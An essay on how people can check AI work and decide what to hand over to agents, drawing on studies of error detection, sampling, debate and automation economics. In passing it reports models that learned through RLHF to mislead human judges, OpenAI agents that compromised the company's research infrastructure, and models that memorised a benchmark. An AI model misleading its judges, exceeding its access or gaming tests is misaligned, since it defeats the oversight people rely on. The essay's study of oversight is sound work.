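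Some checks require judgement, and a program that does them can miss errors or flag correct work. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for made-up references in scientific papers. They wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the genuine references. Among the programs developed independently of the test, the one with the fewest false alarms only looked up each reference's identification number, and it caught 22% of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% but wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine references. Systems that combined the researchers' own program with a language model caught at least 97% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine references. However, the researchers developed their program alongside the test, so it may do worse on other kinds of fake.

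False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 references are fake. At those rates, Opus 4.7 would flag nine of them along with about 1,540 genuine ones. This narrows the search, but somebody would still have to look up about 1,550 references instead of 10,000.

The ranking of the programs also depends on what counts as a fake reference. If a reference lists a real paper under the wrong conference, some people would call it a fabrication and others a mistake. When Kim and colleagues changed the definition, a different program ranked first. The conferences that use such programs haven't agreed on a definition, so here too somebody has to decide what the check is for.

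### What can a random sample show?

Suppose a program translates 10,000 letters for a hospital, and a translator checks 300 of them, chosen at random, without finding an error. If the program gets a share *p* of all letters wrong, the chance that *n* random letters contain no errors is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

We want the error rate at which such a clean sample would be surprising, say with a chance of only 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

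*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean letters, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Strictly, if the rate were 1% or higher, the chance of finding no errors in 300 letters would be less than 5%. Lijo's figure of 352 clean drafts for an error rate of 0.85% comes from the same calculation. If the translator finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

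A sample of 300 letters with no errors supports nearly the same conclusion about a million letters as about 10,000, which makes sampling more attractive as programs produce more. But the sample has to be random. If the translator checks only what arrives on Monday morning, the result may not apply to letters from a clinic that sends its post on Fridays.

It also assumes that the translator notices every error, which checkers rarely do. If this translator misses 40% of errors, finding none in the sample only puts the error rate below about 1.7%.

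Even a sample with no mistakes doesn't show which of the other 9,700 letters contain mistakes, and nearly 100 of them could. Sampling is also very unlikely to catch rare, disastrous mistakes. If one letter in 100,000 contains a wrong dose that could kill the patient, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including such a letter. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the translator would have to check about 300,000 letters and find no dangerous mistakes. It would make more sense to pick out every letter that mentions a dose, have a program compare the numbers, and have a person read those letters in full.

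### Where should the reviewers' time go?

That hospital knows in advance which letters are dangerous, but often nobody knows where a program is weak until people have checked some of its work, and every check uses part of the budget. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns where checks are most useful as it uses the budget.

Their main example is a survey. A language model predicts how people will answer each question, which costs almost nothing. Real answers cost money, and the firm uses them to correct the model's averages. If the model's predictions follow people's real answers closely, a few real answers are enough to correct it. If they don't, the firm needs many. Let *A* be the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the predictions, *w* the importance of the question, and *c* the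 cost of one real answer. If the firm knew *A* for every question, the best number of real answers for each would be proportional to

√(*wA*/*c*).

In a real survey with 68 questions, *A* ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions with the lowest and highest values are equally important and equally expensive, the harder one should get about three times as many answers, because its *A* is about 10 times as large and √10 is about 3.2. With 100 answers to divide between them, giving 76 to the harder question and 24 to the other makes the total variance 21% lower than an equal split would.

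Since the firm doesn't know *A*, the algorithm estimates it along the way:

1. It collects a few real answers to every question and compares them with the model's predictions.
2. It estimates *A* for each question and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger if it has seen few answers.
3. It buys the next answer for the question where, by this cautious estimate, one more would reduce the error most for its cost.
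4. It updates its estimates and repeats the last two steps until the money runs out.

The allowance corrects for an unlucky start. If the first few predictions for a difficult question happen to be good, the question looks easy, but the algorithm returns to it because there is so little evidence about it so far.

In simulations, the algorithm achieved the same accuracy as an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. In the real survey, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The algorithm got most of the benefit of knowing *A* perfectly, so the saving was small mainly because an equal division was already quite good. When Ye and colleagues made the questions differ in importance and cost as well as difficulty, the error was up to 40% lower than with an equal division.

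A hospital could use the same method to divide its translators' time among kinds of letter, with greater weight on those that mention doses. But the method is designed to give an accurate error rate for each kind, not to find the faulty letters.

### When the volume doubles

Software companies traditionally have a colleague review every proposed change before it goes into a product. AI has made this much harder to sustain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and reviewing them became the constraint.

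Suppose a developer reviews ten changes a week for half an hour each. If the number of changes doubles, the reviews take ten hours instead of five, or each change gets 15 minutes, or some changes get no human review. A company that hoped to save its developers' time may find that they spend the time they used to spend writing code on reviewing it.

However, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which suggests that the extra changes were about as sound as the earlier ones. The total harm could still have risen. If developers undo 2% of changes, they undo two out of 100 and four out of 200, so failures double when output doubles.

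The share of reverted changes also reflects only the errors that somebody noticed. A change that crashes a website will probably be reverted within the hour, but one that makes the code harder to understand or leaves an opening for hackers may stay for years. The larger volume of work leaves reviewers less time per change and also makes it less likely that anyone will trace a later problem to its source. The result would be more convincing if the share of reverted changes were still stable after a few years.

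Waiting to see whether a change causes problems is safer if a company releases it to a few users first. If the change crashes one session in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 sessions will produce about ten crashes, and the company can withdraw the change before most users see it. This works when failures appear quickly, are easy to see and can be reversed. A hospital can't use this method to find a wrong dose, because the first failure may kill a patient.

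### Who can judge a research proposal?

The consequences of research may take years to appear, and people see them only for projects that somebody carried out. If a committee rejects a brilliant proposal, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. Choosing between proposals therefore depends on judgement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models have such judgement. It used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and experts had judged which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

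The test has only 92 pairs, and tossing a coin for each would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20. The best model's result is at the edge of that range, and luck is a more plausible explanation because this was the best of several models. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by luck, and the rerun gives no sign that newer models are closing it.

People's 77% also shows how uncertain the standard is. If each expert picks the better proposal 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two experts will agree about 77% of the time. But experts from the same field probably share some mistakes. They could all undervalue an unfashionable idea, and a model that recognised its worth would lose points for disagreeing with them. We would need the results of the research to know who was right.

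Surprisingly, the companies whose models proved VP ≠ VNP have models that do very badly here. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of attempted proofs and have a program mark every one, whereas no program can mark a research proposal, so models have far less to learn from. AI may improve most slowly at the tasks that are hardest for people to check.

### Can AI help people judge?

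If people can't judge an answer on their own, another AI might help by pointing out its faults. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, which would give the honest side an advantage even if the judge knows much less than the debaters.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and two possible answers, and 88% of the time when they also read a debate between two models that had the story. The judges didn't have to trust the debaters entirely, because a program marked which of their quotations from the story were genuine.

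Those judges had no prior opinions about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a harder subject, claims about COVID-19 on which people already held views. Judges who read a debate between two AI advisers did about 10% better overall than those who heard from a single adviser. The benefit was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs. Sceptics who had first misjudged the claims also moved towards the right answer, but by only 4.7%. Debate evidently helps less when the judge has a reason to resist the better argument.

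A single persuasive AI can make people's judgement worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), which studied a common method of training models to give answers that people rate highly. People had limited time to judge a model's answers from before and after this training. On questions about long texts and on programming problems, the trained model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% for the texts and 18.3% for the programs.

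The experiments' results are compatible, because an AI that learns to please its judge may learn to hide its mistakes, while an opponent has an incentive to reveal them. The opponent's objection is most useful if the judge can verify it, for example by looking at a quotation or running the program on an input that makes it fail. Debaters who disagreed about a research proposal would have fewer facts that the judge could check, since nobody has yet done the proposed experiments.

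## When should more of the work be handed over?

A hospital that lets a program translate its appointment letters will eventually consider letting it translate discharge letters too. It could wait until tests show that the program handles them reliably, or it could start now and fix problems as they come up. Kay recommended waiting. Some AI companies come closer to the second approach, at least in their own research.

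### Small steps or wide use?

Kay wanted machines to take over translation "gradually, almost imperceptibly", starting with text editing. He expected the designer of the translators' editor to watch people use it before proposing extensions, and to try several forms of each extension.

OpenAI has moved much faster with AI agents. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The agents weren't reliable by Kay's standard. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks had needed at least one human intervention. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with more restrictions.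 It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

Another failure was much easier to put right. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anyone can look for mistakes in a published proof, and few people will have relied on a result that is one day old.

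A rough calculation shows when it makes sense to start early. Suppose a program handles *v* cases a day and makes a harmful mistake in a share *q* of them. If each mistake costs *L* and people take *d* days to notice the fault and fix it, the total loss before the repair is

*v* × *q* × *L* × *d*.

An online shop might use a program to translate 1,000 product descriptions a day. If 2% are wrong, each error costs £1, and customers' complaints reveal the fault within three days, the shop loses £60. A company that prints 1,000 drug leaflets a day might use a program that makes a dangerous mistake in one leaflet in 10,000. If each mistake costs £100,000 and nobody notices for 90 days, the company loses £900,000. Suppose each program saves £500 a day and 90 days of testing would reveal the fault. Testing first would cost either business £45,000 in lost savings, so it is worthwhile only for the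 leaflet company, even though that company's program is 200 times as accurate.

A small trial limits the harm but delays the discovery of rare faults. With ten leaflets a day, the company would wait nearly three years, on average, for the first dangerous mistake. So for errors that are rare, severe and irreversible, learning from failure doesn't work well at any scale, and Kay's rule is better. The company could let the program translate the general text and have people check every dose.

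Both policies work better in stable conditions. Lessons from last month's failures, like a record of success, are useful only if next month's cases are similar. But moving in small steps is a greater disadvantage when the programs themselves change quickly. If an office takes a year to approve a program and a better one comes out every four months, it will always be about three versions behind.

It also matters who is harmed by failures and who learns from them. Kay objected that engineering suffers from failures that science benefits from. When a company tries out agents on its own research, it bears most of the harm from their failures and also learns from them. When it sells a fallible system, its customers bear much of the harm while the company learns from the failures. Wide use is easier to justify if the people who might be harmed know about the risk and share in the benefits.

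### Why stop short of full automation?

Even where mistakes do little harm, automating a whole task can be too expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that decides how accurate a program to build. More training examples, longer training and a larger model all improve accuracy, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Once the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save, the firm should stop and leave the rest of the work to people.

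Li and colleagues measure the rest of the work using entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. Suppose a hospital's post room sorts letters among eight equally busy departments. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so it takes three questions to identify the department, and the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a program narrows the choice to two equally likely departments, one question is left, or 1 bit. More generally, the uncertainty a program leaves is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer, so a program scores very badly when it is confident and wrong.

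People make mistakes too, so the model counts the work as finished when the uncertainty falls to the level people normally reach. Let *H*₀ be the uncertainty at the start, *H* what the program leaves, and *H*ₘ the level people reach. The share of the work left to people is

(*H* − *H*ₘ) / (*H*₀ − *H*ₘ).

If people normally reach 0.2 bits, a program that leaves 1 bit leaves them 0.8/2.8, or 29%, of the work.

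Suppose sorting by hand costs £84,000 a year, and a program costs £7,500 a year divided by the number of bits of uncertainty it leaves, so halving the uncertainty doubles the price.

| Uncertainty left | Work left to people | Cost of people | Cost of program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits (no program) | 100% | £84,000 | £0 | £84,000 |
| 1 bit | 29% | £24,000 | £7,500 | £31,500 |
| 0.5 bits | 11% | £9,000 | £15,000 | £24,000 |
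| 0.2 bits | 0% | £0 | £37,500 | £37,500 |

The hospital does best with the program that leaves 0.5 bits and a person who does the last 11% of the work. But if ten such hospitals share a program that costs no more than before, full automation costs them £37,500 in total. Stopping at 0.5 bits would cost them £105,000, because they would pay for ten times as much labour.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks in American occupations, such as inspecting luggage. They fine-tuned image-recognition models with different amounts of data, training and computing power to estimate how much accuracy costs, and surveyed 3,778 people on topics including how often workers make mistakes. A task with two possible answers was much easier to automate than one with 500. A small program could do 80% of the two-answer task and 35% of the 500-answer task, while a medium-sized program could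 do 91% and 75%.

The table shows how much of the work would save employers money if it were automated, measured by the wages and benefits they pay for the parts that computer vision could do.

| Who shares a program | Fully automated | Partly automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement, even in the long run. Their estimates support this only if each firm, or at most each industry, builds its own program for each task. Many firms now rent general-purpose models, whose developers already spread the cost over millions of users. Renting is closer to the second row, though a firm may still have to pay to adapt the model to its own work.

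If the firms in each industry shared a program, some tasks would be worth automating fully and others only partly. Automation would save 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks such as identifying species, but these involve more than 250 categories. Less than half of that work would be worth automating even partly, and none of it fully.

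I think the model makes partial automation look better than it is, because it assumes that a person's time is proportional to the uncertainty the program leaves. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people took longer to react when there were more possibilities. But a clerk has to open and read a letter whether there are eight possible departments or two. If reading takes up most of the time, a program that leaves 1 bit of uncertainty saves much less than 71% of the work, while full automation saves all of it. Kay's point about checking applies here too. The model also leaves out the harm done by errors, which might be a better reason to keep a person involved than the expense of making the program more accurate.

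### From written rules to examples

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had earlier drawn a different boundary between people and computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they argued that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, but mostly help workers in other tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading people. By this definition, bookkeeping and repetitive assembly were routine, while medical diagnosis, legal writing and driving a truck were not. The distinction relies on Polanyi's point that people can do things they cannot explain, since a programmer cannot write down rules for those tasks.

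They tested the theory on American data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine work faster. They estimated that the change in tasks could account for 60% of the shift in demand towards university graduates between 1970 and 1998.

Systems that learn from examples have weakened the theory, because people no longer have to state a rule to automate a task. The theory classed diagnosis as non-routine, but GPT-5 did better than the doctors in the kidney trial. Machine translation has made similar progress. In Li and colleagues' model, the cost of automating a task depends on things like the number of possible answers and how much data the program needs, and it makes no difference whether anyone can write down the task's rules.

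A boundary like the old one may still exist, because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can mark, such as proofs and code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found evidence of this in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

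Today, whether people can grade the answers is therefore a better guide to what to hand over than whether they can write the rules. The limit on what can be handed over may also move as developers collect more human judgements to train on.

### How fast is the boundary moving?

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

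The success rate differed much more between kinds of task than between March and the later measurement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The change has been even faster on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about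 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This rise in the success rate means a client can spend much longer checking an agent's work and still save time. If someone has to redo every failed project from scratch, an agent saves time on average on an 11.5-hour project only if reviewing its work takes less than 17 minutes at a success rate of 2.5%, or less than four and three-quarter hours at 41.3%. So trying an agent first was a waste of time for most such projects in 2025 but is now often worthwhile.

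The index leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people, and made sure every project came with a complete brief. Someone had therefore already turned a client's vague wishes into a specification, which is a large part of solving an ill-structured problem. The researchers also had evaluators judge each project as a whole, because they found that a design could meet every requirement on a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

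Whether an agent can complete a task also depends on how long the task is. METR measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months.

Few people would hand over important work to something that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has shown that METR's data fit a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks completes 80% of those that take 77 minutes and 99% of those that take three and a half minutes. Someone who needs 99% reliability and can't check the results would have to hand over very small pieces, much as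 Kay recommended.

### Just inside and just outside the boundary

People often can't tell which tasks a model can do well. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had access to GPT-4. In one part, the consultants did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing new products and writing marketing copy. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

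The other part was the business problem from Lijo's calculation, which the researchers had designed to be just outside GPT-4's ability. The consultants had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. Using GPT-4 lowered the share of right answers from 84.5% to 70%, and to 60% among consultants trained to use it.

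Both parts were ordinary work for a consultant, and people had no sign that the second needed more care. The experiment doesn't show how common such problems are, because the researchers deliberately looked for one. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current models would probably do much better on that problem. But the difference between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's figures suggests that the boundary is still very uneven, even within one company's research.

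How much work to hand over can also depend on how much time is available. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research problems in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

### When to measure again

An organisation that divides work according to measured performance has to measure each kind of task separately, and do so again whenever it gets a new system. An average can be misleading. Suppose that reviewing an agent's work takes 27% as long as doing it by hand, as in GDPval, and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. At OpenAI's overall success rate of 46%, work that would take 100 hours by hand takes 81 hours, with 27 spent on review and 54 on redoing failures. For monitoring training runs, where the agent fails 21% of the time, the total is 48 hours.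 For writing serving code, where it fails 75% of the time, the total is 102 hours, so people should keep doing that task by hand for now.

New measurements are most useful when a task's success rate is close to the threshold for handing it over. A slightly better model would make it worthwhile to hand over the serving code, so that task needs a new test with every release. For monitoring, the success rate would have to fall from 79% to below 27% before people should take the work back, so a quick check is enough. A test with 100 cases can measure a success rate of 25% only to within about eight or nine percentage points, but this imprecision matters little near the threshold because it makes little difference there who does the work.

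Newer models aren't always better. In the test of choosing between research proposals, for example, three newer models did worse than the best earlier one. So even tasks that an organisation handed over long ago need an occasional check.

It is best to test models on the organisation's own cases and to keep those cases private. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence that models had memorised parts of a well-known programming test. The models identified the faulty file from only a description of the fault, and did so far more often in the software the test used than in other software. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects secret for a similar reason.

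### Reasons that don't depend on performance

OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents produced. This may be partly because agents aren't good at it, since researchers interviewed for the November report criticised their research judgement. That reason will disappear when agents improve, but there are other reasons to keep some work with people however good agents become.

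Somebody has to decide what the work is for. A hospital that saves money on translation might spend it on nurses or on longer appointments. A program could perhaps predict which the managers would choose, or set out the consequences of each, but a correct prediction wouldn't give it the right to decide.

Keeping the goal with people and handing over everything else is harder than it sounds. In Simon's example of designing a house, the client discovers many of the requirements during the work. A client who receives a finished design from a program has fewer chances to find out what they want. The same could happen to scientists who let agents do all their experiments and read only the conclusions. To choose good goals, they may need to do some of the work themselves, even if an agent would do it faster.

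Another reason to keep some people is that the hospital may need to take the work back. The supplier may withdraw the program or raise its price, or the hospital may discover a serious fault in it. Suppose the hospital could replace all its translators, but could keep one for an extra £40,000 a year. If it had to stop using the program, finding new translators and paying for the delays would cost £600,000 without that person and £100,000 with them. Keeping the translator is then worthwhile if the chance of having to stop is above 8% a year, even if the program translates better than the person does.

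Such a fallback can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Stopping was a sensible use of the team's time, but if OpenAI had to restrict its agents again, it might need to rebuild that help from scratch.

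The fallback can be another program instead of a person. In August OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of research on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A hospital could keep a second translation program from another supplier. This would help if the first supplier went out of business, but would help less if both programs had the same fault. The hospital would still need the translator for that case, and the translator would have to keep translating some letters by hand to stay in practice.
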